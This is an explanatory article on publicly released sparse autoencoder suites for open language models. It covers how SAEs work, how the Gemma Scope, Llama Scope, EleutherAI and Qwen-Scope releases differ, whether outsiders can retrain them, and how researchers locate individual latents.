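# Public sparse autoencoder suites as shared reference points for interpretability

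## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why share a trained one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one. Researchers train it on the numbers that a language model computes while processing text. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates any given set of those numbers by adding together a few of them. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its output. Google DeepMind, Fudan University's OpenMOSS group, EleutherAI and Qwen have all published suites of trained SAEs for open models, with each suite covering one model or model family. Independent groups can then examine the same dictionary entries.

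### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. An SAE reads activations at a particular place in the network, called its site, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of a single MLP.

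Each position in such a vector corresponds to a neuron. Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, as researchers once hoped all would, but many respond to a mix of unrelated things, which makes the vector hard to read one number at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

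The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model itself is supposed to represent. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The interference between features stays tolerable if few of them are present on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced this in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. Real text also seems to involve few features at a time. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that draws on relativity to answer a question about Einstein and on eggs to write about omelettes, but rarely needs relativity for an omelette.

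Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that if features lie along directions rather than along neurons, and only a few are present at once, then a method that rebuilds every activation from a few directions might recover them. Superposition is still a hypothesis, however. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Readable dictionary entries are therefore weak evidence about how the model stores its concepts.

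### Encoding and rebuilding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into a much longer code $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that code back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's suite, write the two steps as

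$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the two matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the two bias vectors $\mathbf{b}$. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the $M$ columns together make up the dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and has its own direction and value in the code. The number of latents, $M$, is the SAE's width, which ranges from about 16,000 to about a million in Gemma Scope.

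The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay active. Early SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU lets through many small positive values that have little to do with what the latent responds to, and two later rules remove them. The first is TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4. It keeps the $k$ largest values for each token:

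$$\text{TopK}(\mathbf{z})_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{z} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU instead gives every latent a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own, which training sets along with everything else:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}(\mathbf{z})_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

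TopK activates the same number of latents for every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary, so it can use more for tokens that need them.

Training lowers a loss with two parts, averaged over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. There is a tradeoff between the two, because with a dictionary of fixed size a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. This is easy to train with, but it penalises large values as well as numerous ones, so it shrinks every latent towards zero and damages the reconstruction. For JumpReLU, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan,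 Lieberum et al., 2024) replaced it with a count of the active latents, $\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$. TopK needs no penalty, since $k$ already caps the count.

Counting creates a difficulty for training. A tiny change in a threshold usually alters nothing for a given activation, so the ordinary procedure, which follows the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Averaged over many activations, though, the loss does change smoothly with the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from the cases where the encoder's output falls within a narrow window around the threshold. The slope for latent $i$ is

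$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left( \mathbb{E}\left[ I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i \right] - \lambda \right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction the latent contributes at the threshold and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how often its value lands there. The threshold rises as long as borderline uses of the latent save less squared error than $\lambda$, and falls when they save more. In other words, $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent.

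### An encoding by hand

Suppose an SAE with four latents receives an activation with only two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (1.5,\ 1.5)$. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, all of length one. Every bias is zero, and each latent has a threshold of 0.5. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. For latent 1, whose direction is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, the result is $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 2.1$.

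| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.3 | 0 |

The code is $(2.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The decoder multiplies the one active latent by its direction, which gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 2.1 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (1.68,\ 1.26)$. The reconstruction error is $(-0.18,\ 0.24)$, and its squared length is $0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09$.

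Plain ReLU would have kept latent 2 at 0.3, giving an exact reconstruction with two active latents instead of one. Keeping latent 2 reduces the squared error by 0.09 but adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so any $\lambda$ above 0.09 favours leaving it out. Lowering every encoder bias to −0.5 would also turn it off under ReLU, but would reduce latent 1 from 2.1 to 1.6 and raise the squared error to 0.34. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU because its threshold removes the weak latent without shrinking the strong one. TopK with $k = 1$ would give the same code here.

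The example also shows why single neurons are misleading. The first number of the activation is positive when either latent 1 or latent 4 is active, so it is impossible to tell from that number alone which latent is active.

### Measuring the result

Researchers describe a trained SAE with a few standard figures. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. If the mean in the worked example were $(0,\ 0)$, the second error would be $1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$, and the FVU would be $0.09 / 4.5$, or 2%. (In practice both errors are averages over many tokens.)

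Delta loss measures how much the language model's error in predicting the next token rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation and the later layers run on it. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it, so an error of the same relative size does less harm in a sublayer's output. When Gao and colleagues put reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, its prediction loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

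Good reconstruction and sparsity scores do not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but it would explain nothing. Lieberum and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

### Latents, features and labels

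Many early papers used "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for a concept in the language model. Lieberum and colleagues distinguish a latent, which is a part of the SAE created by training, from a feature, which belongs to the language model and may not exist. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of the concept and it also affects the concept causally, so that raising or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

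A latent may match only part of a feature. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream lowered the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction, which is good evidence that the latent has a causal role. But it is not the model's general apostrophe detector. It isn't active on all apostrophes, and other latents in the same dictionary cover those in words like "I'll" and "don't".

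Training does not name the latents. Researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and usually have a language model write a short description, called a label. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, then had a language model predict from the label alone how strongly the latent would respond to other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They printed the results for the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, meaning it had no predictive value.

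### The cost of a suite

Running a trained SAE takes little compute, since it amounts to two matrix multiplications and a threshold, but training a full set takes a great deal. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. They also trained some transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a sublayer's output from its input, so that their latents describe what the sublayer does to an activation. The project used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a thousand terabytes). Google DeepMind also puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model of the family.

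Activations from 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, or some 3,400 four-byte numbers per token. The team trained SAEs at three sites in each of the model's 42 layers, which multiplied the storage needed. They kept the data because they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them. Storage also let them retrain SAEs and try different values of $\lambda$ on the same data. But training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

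Few university groups could afford this training once, let alone for every paper. Before Gemma Scope, SAE work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the largest SAEs were trained on proprietary models such as GPT-4, which outsiders could not run. If one laboratory pays for the training and publishes the weights, everyone else can download them.

Two groups that want to argue about the same latent need the same trained file, so publishing only the training recipe is not enough, even for groups that can afford to follow it. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and Barez and colleagues report that different seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries. Entry numbers also don't carry over from one run to another.

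Google DeepMind likens SAEs to a microscope, and a public suite gives every laboratory the same SAEs, with the same directions, thresholds and feature numbering. Laboratory sciences share reference materials for a similar purpose, but they also write operating standards, which are rules for carrying out a technique and judging whether its result is acceptable. A public suite standardizes the SAEs but may not standardize how researchers use them.

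## What has been released, and how do the suites differ?

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, posted dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B in July 2024. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope a month later, and OpenMOSS followed in October with Llama Scope, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025 for the newer Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen-Scope in spring 2026. The suites differ in how much of a model they cover, how sparse their codes are, and how much their makers disclosed about training. Only some come with enough information for an outsider to train a comparable dictionary.

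### Models, layers and sites

Most of Gemma Scope is a regular grid of 408 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers): the joined output of the attention heads before the sublayer's last linear step, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each site in each layer has two SAEs of different widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model.

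Another 23 SAEs fall outside the grid. Three layers of each model have an SAE with about a million latents. Three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the chat version of 9B have SAEs on the residual stream only. The rest fill in the widths between 16,000 and 524,000 at one middle layer of each model, so that each SAE is twice as wide as the one before. Lieberum and colleagues added these for research on feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE seems to break up into several more specific latents in a wider one. They also trained a transcoder for every MLP in the 2B model.

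The count of 431 includes one SAE for each combination of model, layer, site and width. The team published several versions of each at different levels of sparsity, bringing the total to over 2,000. Researchers therefore need to give the L0 along with those four properties to identify an SAE in Gemma Scope. For example, Lieberum and colleagues list the SAE in the suite's online demo under the 2B model's residual stream, layer 20, width 16k, average L0 71.

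Llama Scope contains 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. OpenMOSS trained four for each of the model's 32 layers at each of two widths, 32K and 128K, with no sparsity variants. Three of the four are SAEs on the same kinds of site as in Gemma Scope, and the fourth is a transcoder for the MLP.

Qwen-Scope covers more models but fewer sites. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the suite has 14 groups of weights for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. It has SAEs on the residual stream after every layer and none on the sublayers. The seven models have 272 layers in total, with two SAEs per layer, so the suite contains 544 SAEs. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Six of the seven are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The seventh is the chat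 version of Qwen3.5-27B.

EleutherAI's dictionaries are less complete. The second version of its Llama 3 8B release covers the residual stream at selected layers, but EleutherAI states that only the SAE for layer 24 finished training. The others are checkpoints from step 7,000 or earlier, which the group planned to replace as training continued. The commit history ends on 16 July 2024 with six entries, and the file listing still showed six entries some ten months later. The layer 11 dictionary on that page, for example, is only partly trained. For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers only the MLPs of layers 23 and 29.

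Several other public releases are narrower. The interpretability company Goodfire published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but its SAE for the 8B model covers only layer 19. OpenMOSS followed its original suite with *Llama Scope R1*, for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek retrained to reason at length. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a more recent upload to Hugging Face, which hosts most of these files, has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, but its maker trained each one on only 110 million tokens of programming text.

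### Dictionaries that span several layers

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of the suites, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's release announcement (2025). In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs at the same three sites in every layer of Gemma 3, at all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every dictionary has a second version for the chat model of the same size.

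The team wanted the suite to support circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. Transcoders suit this better than SAEs do, since they model what a sublayer computes. But part of what an MLP does is roughly linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on that part too. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained every transcoder both without and with a skip connection, an extra matrix that carries the input $\mathbf{x}$ straight to the predicted output:

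$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The skip matrix models the linear part, so the latents only need to model the rest. In the team's tests, it lowered reconstruction error at a given L0.

A feature may also persist through several layers. Separate SAEs would each have their own latent for it, and nothing in the files would connect those latents. A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several layers at once. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and helps rebuild the activations of that layer and later ones, so a single latent can represent the feature across layers. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the MLPs in every layer, predicting their outputs from their inputs.

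Cross-layer transcoders need many parameters because each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. McDougall and colleagues note that the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B.

### Width, sparsity and activation rule

L0 has a slightly different meaning in each suite. Qwen-Scope uses TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100, and Qwen specifies on its model card that exactly 100 latents stay active in the larger setting. In Gemma Scope, L0 is an average. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE with several values of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ and measured the resulting L0, so the labels have uneven values such as 71.

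For Gemma Scope 2 the team chose the L0 in advance. It replaced the simple count of active latents with a penalty on the distance from a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

With a target of 50 active latents, a code with 60 has a penalty of $\frac{2}{50} \times 10^2 = 4$ times $\lambda$, and so does a code with 40. The old penalty would have been lower for the code with 40. The targets are 10 and 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for those at the four selected layers.

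McDougall and colleagues made two other changes to how latents are trained. Gemma Scope has a cluster of latents that are active on a very large share of tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, the team added a penalty on such latents, which they found could remove every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, which trains the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. According to Google DeepMind, this helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first suite. Latents from the two suites therefore come from different training objectives, even where the width and L0 are about the same.

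OpenMOSS trained the Llama Scope SAEs with a variant of TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU. Neuronpedia's entry for one of them, *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, lists JumpReLU as the architecture. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, rather than staying fixed as it would in a TopK SAE.

Qwen-Scope's settings also limit what users can compare. For the five ordinary models, the two SAEs at each layer have the same width and differ only in $k$. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the SAE with 32K latents has a $k$ of 50 and the SAE with 128K has a $k$ of 100. If these two SAEs behave differently, users can't tell from the released files whether width or sparsity is responsible.

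| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | EleutherAI (Llama 3 8B, v2) | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Released** | August 2024 | October 2024 | July 2024 | December 2025 | April–May 2026 |
| **Models** | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers each of 27B and 9B chat | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| **Sites** | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders for 2B | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders | Residual stream | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders; multi-layer dictionaries | Residual stream |
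| **Widths** | 16K to 1M | 32K, 128K | 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K |
| **L0 settings** | Several per SAE, measured after training | One | One | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 and 100 |
| **Activation rule** | JumpReLU | TopK in training, then JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK |
| **Training text** | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama | RedPajama v2 sample | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chat data for chat versions | Sample of Qwen's pretraining data |
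| **Is the text public?** | No | Yes | Yes | Only the chat prompts | No |
| **Training code** | In-house, with a public tutorial | Public | Public | In-house | Model card has code for use only |
| **Licence** | CC-BY-4.0 | Apache-2.0 | MIT | CC-BY-4.0 | Custom Qwen licence |
| **Seeds** | One | One | One | Extra seeds for one width and L0 at selected layers | One |

Some apparent differences between the suites are only differences in naming. Lieberum and colleagues write "131K" for the width that OpenMOSS and Qwen call "128K", and both mean 131,072 latents. Inconsistent layer numbering can cause more serious mistakes. In the Qwen Team's paper, the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B run from 1 to 48, but the files on Qwen's model card run from 0 to 47. Both Gemma suites count from 0. EleutherAI apparently does too, since its folder for layer 24 corresponds to a commit message about the "25th layer".

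A latent's number identifies it only if the dictionary is also specified. The Qwen Team describes an English prompt that got a response with stray Chinese in it. The team traced the problem to latent 6159, which activates on Chinese text, and suppressing that latent kept the response in English. But each of the suite's 544 dictionaries has a latent 6159, and there is no reason to expect the others to be related to Chinese.

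### The training text

Google and Qwen trained their SAEs on text from the same sources as their models' pretraining data, which neither company has published. Gemma Scope used the pretraining distribution of Gemma 1, the generation before the models that the SAEs describe. Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Alibaba Cloud reports using 0.5 billion tokens for the Qwen SAEs, a sixteenth of the number used for most Gemma Scope widths.

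Because the training text is private, outsiders can only guess at how it shaped the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. The SAEs performed best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, the European Parliament's multilingual proceedings. They conjecture that Europarl was worst because the training text is mostly English. That is plausible, but a researcher who finds a poor latent for some Portuguese construction cannot check how much Portuguese the training text contained.

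OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on SlimPajama, a cleaned-up public corpus from the chip company Cerebras. EleutherAI used RedPajama, another public corpus. Its first Llama 3 8B release lists a sample of the original version, and its second used a sample of RedPajama v2, which comes to about 8.5 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. Neither group could use Llama's own pretraining text because Meta hasn't published it. So a company that makes a model can match the SAE's training text to the model's, while outside groups have to use other text but can disclose what they used.

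McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 by further training the finished base-model SAEs on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma chat models generated the responses. For the first Gemma Scope, the team instead trained its chat SAEs from scratch on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers.

The choice of text can matter even between two checkpoints of the same run. The code-domain suite for Qwen3.8-27B was trained on 50 million tokens of programming text and then on another 60 million. Its uploader reports that the earlier checkpoints reconstruct the model's reasoning text better than the final ones do, and has kept them available for that reason. This is one uploader's measurement on one model, but it is a reason to be careful when using a dictionary on text unlike its training data.

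### Code, settings and licences

Lieberum and colleagues published nearly all the training details for Gemma Scope, but not their training code. They give the learning rate ($7 \times 10^{-5}$), the optimiser and its settings, the batch size (4,096 activations), the initial thresholds and how they initialised the weights. Before training, they scaled the activations at each site to a common average size, because raw sizes differ by orders of magnitude and would make the same $\lambda$ have a different effect at each site. They left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and shuffled the activations in batches of about a million. They suspect that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference but did not test this.

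The team also wrote a tutorial that implements JumpReLU training in two common programming frameworks, and released Mishax, the tool it used to read Gemma 2's internal activations. A competent outsider could use these materials to train a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2, but wouldn't have Google's text or pipeline.

OpenMOSS and EleutherAI published their training code. OpenMOSS's repository also has tools for interpreting and displaying latents. EleutherAI's library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, trains TopK dictionaries on language models from Hugging Face and roughly follows OpenAI's published recipe. Unlike Google's pipeline, it recomputes activations for every training run, which avoids storing them on disk but makes trying other settings slower.

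The suites also differ in what comes with the weights. Each Llama Scope dictionary has a settings file of about a kilobyte and a second file that describes the language model. The settings file in EleutherAI's first release is 92 bytes long, enough for a few basic settings but hardly a full record of the run. A Qwen-Scope file contains the two weight matrices and the two bias vectors, and Qwen supplies code to load them, extract active latents and run a small demo.

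Most of the licences are permissive. CC-BY-4.0, Apache-2.0 and MIT all allow modification and commercial use, as long as users keep the required credits and notices. These terms cover the dictionaries but not the language models, which users also need. Lieberum and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 has a separate custom licence.

Qwen's terms are stricter. Its model card forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and users who break the rule lose their permission automatically. This seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's paper, which presents the suite as a tool for developing models and shows how to use it to change their behaviour. A company that suppresses a latent to stop its product from switching into Chinese is interfering with the model, and it is unclear whether Qwen would call that scientific research. The card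 reserves the right of final interpretation for the project's owner.

### Could an outsider retrain a dictionary?

A group's success depends on whether it wants a comparable dictionary, trained on the same model and text with the same method, or the published file itself, with the same latents numbered the same way.

The main obstacle to training a comparable dictionary is getting the same text. All the language models can be downloaded, and the widths, activation rules and L0 settings are easy to copy once their makers have stated them. Training code saves work, but a published recipe can replace it, as Gemma Scope's nearly does. An undisclosed sample of text has no substitute, so an outsider could train dictionaries comparable to Llama Scope and EleutherAI's finished dictionaries, but not to Qwen-Scope or most of either Gemma suite.

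A university group can retrain a dictionary it has reason to doubt, although not all 256 in Llama Scope. Running an 8-billion-parameter model forward takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and training an SAE with 131,072 latents on the model's 4,096-number activations adds about 6 billion more. For 8.5 billion tokens, the total is about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A single data-centre GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need five or six days.

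Reproducing the published file is much harder, because the outsider would also need the seed and the exact order of the data. It isn't clear that even Google could do it for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs read from a shared stream of stored activations, and jobs that ran at different speeds did not always see the same data or see it in the same order. They considered the gain in efficiency well worth this. As a result, two Gemma Scope SAEs with the same site and width but a different L0 may have been trained on slightly different data, so a comparison between them isn't perfectly controlled.

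EleutherAI's unfinished checkpoints make it hard to compare retrained dictionaries with the published ones. If a group retrained the layer 11 dictionary on the full 8.5 billion tokens, it couldn't tell whether a difference from the published version came from the seed or from the extra training.

Outsiders can check part of Gemma Scope 2 even though its pretraining text is private. The chat SAEs start from base SAEs that anyone can download. The prompts for their further training are public, as are the Gemma models that wrote the responses. An outsider could repeat this second stage, though the new responses would be worded differently from Google's unless the sampling settings and random choices were also the same. The crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders also start from trained single-layer dictionaries, but their further training uses Google's private pretraining text.

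McDougall and colleagues also trained some dictionaries more than once with different random seeds. For each type of dictionary at the four selected layers, and for the cross-layer transcoders, they published extra seeds at one combination of width and L0. Every other combination in the suite has only one run. Outsiders can use the extra seeds to measure how much a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary depends on its random seed. They could not train these repeats themselves without Google's training text. None of the other four suites includes repeat runs.

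## How do separate research groups come to study the same dictionary?

Most dictionaries come into common use through three services. Hugging Face stores the weights, the Python library SAELens loads them by name, and the website Neuronpedia gives each latent a public page. OpenMOSS hoped that open SAEs would become a "common language" for researchers. The three services contribute to this by supplying names that one group can print in a paper and another can look up.

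### From a stored file to a public page

Lieberum and colleagues split the Gemma Scope weights across nine Hugging Face repositories, by model and site. Within each repository, folders are nested by layer, then width, then average L0. Anyone can download a file, but to use it correctly they need to know the SAE's activation rule and exactly where in the model its input activations come from. SAELens handles most of this. The user supplies a release name and an SAE name, and the library finds the matching weights in a built-in list and returns the trained SAE with its settings.

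Google's model card for its Gemma 2 2B residual-stream SAEs, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, gives a few lines of SAELens code as the quickest way to start. Other makers use the same function to load their SAEs. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post announcing a separate set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, gives only a release name and an SAE name for each, so a researcher can switch to one of them by changing two strings.

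Visitors can use Neuronpedia without writing code. They can search the labels, type in a sentence to see which latents respond, or go straight to a latent by entering its model, source (Neuronpedia's word for one SAE) and index. Each latent's page shows a label and passages on which the latent is active. The site also gives each SAE's settings. For example, *0-GEMMASCOPE-RES-131K*, the page for one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, lists the number of latents, the architecture and the Hugging Face folder that holds the weights. It lists a public subset of the Pile as the dataset, although Google trained the SAE on private text. Presumably Neuronpedia takes its example passages from the Pile, so they may not resemble the text used to train the SAE.

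### The address of one latent

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a Gemma Scope latent that is active on the English phrase "living room". The latent's full address has seven parts.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B, base version |
| Suite | Gemma Scope |
| Site | Residual stream |
| Layer | 20 |
| Width | 131K |
| Average L0 | 114 |
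| Index | 122774 |

On Hugging Face, the first six parts lead to the folder `layer_20/width_131k/average_l0_114` in the repository `gemma-scope-9b-pt-res`. On Neuronpedia, the model is `gemma-2-9b`, the source is `20-gemmascope-res-131k`, and the index comes last.

The Neuronpedia name leaves out L0. The layer 0 source has a name of the same form, but Neuronpedia links it to an SAE with an average L0 of 41. A researcher who takes the layer, site and width from a paper but loads a different sparsity variant will find a different latent at index 122774. The index also has no safeguard against copying errors. Dropping one digit gives 12274, which is also a valid index in this dictionary, so the software would return that latent without an error.

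Suite developers also make mistakes with addresses. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* identifies several example latents only by layer and number, such as "Layer 53, feature 50705". It first attributes them to the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and later to the chat version of the 270M model. The first attribution must be correct because the 270M model has only 18 layers, but a reader has to know that to work it out.

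### What "canonical" means

The SAELens release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` contains preselected SAEs, so users don't have to choose among Gemma Scope's sparsity variants. On its model card, Google defines the canonical SAE as the one with an average L0 closest to 100, which it expects to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". The exact selection comes from SAELens's list as of 22 October 2024.

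The rule can select an SAE whose average L0 is some way from 100. At layer 2 of the 2B model, Google's file listing for width 16K shows SAEs with an average L0 of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. The closest to 100 is 141, which is 41 away, while 53 is 47 away. According to a warning at the top of the model card, there are labelling issues and some SAEs appear twice, which may be connected with the near-duplicates at 141 and 142.

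Google published the rule, but the list of choices is part of SAELens, an open-source library from outside Google. Arthur Conmy, the Google DeepMind researcher listed as the card's contact, uploaded folders called "canonical" to Google's repository beside the numbered ones, and the commit history shows that he later deleted some of them. The designation therefore seems to have come jointly from the suite's makers and SAELens, though it is unclear who first proposed it. "Canonical" is best read as "default", because the card contains no test supporting an L0 of 100, and higher values worked better when Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the Gemma Scope SAEs.

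Defaults and ready-made labels still influence which dictionaries researchers study. Kantamneni and colleagues used the L0 114 dictionary for much of their interpretability work because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses the same dictionary in its main experiments.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google replaced the "canonical" label with L0 labels of small, medium and large. In the card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google generally recommends a medium L0 and a width of 64K or 256K, but the sample code loads a 16K SAE with a small L0. Anyone who copies the code unchanged therefore gets neither recommended setting.

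### How widely do researchers use the suites?

Reliable usage figures are scarce. Hugging Face does not track downloads for Google's 2B residual-stream repository or for the landing page that McDougall and colleagues set up for Gemma Scope 2. Citations are an uncertain substitute, since a paper can cite a suite without loading it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies as of October 2026, which gives some idea of the size of the field. But those studies cover SAE research on language in general, including work by groups that trained their own SAEs.

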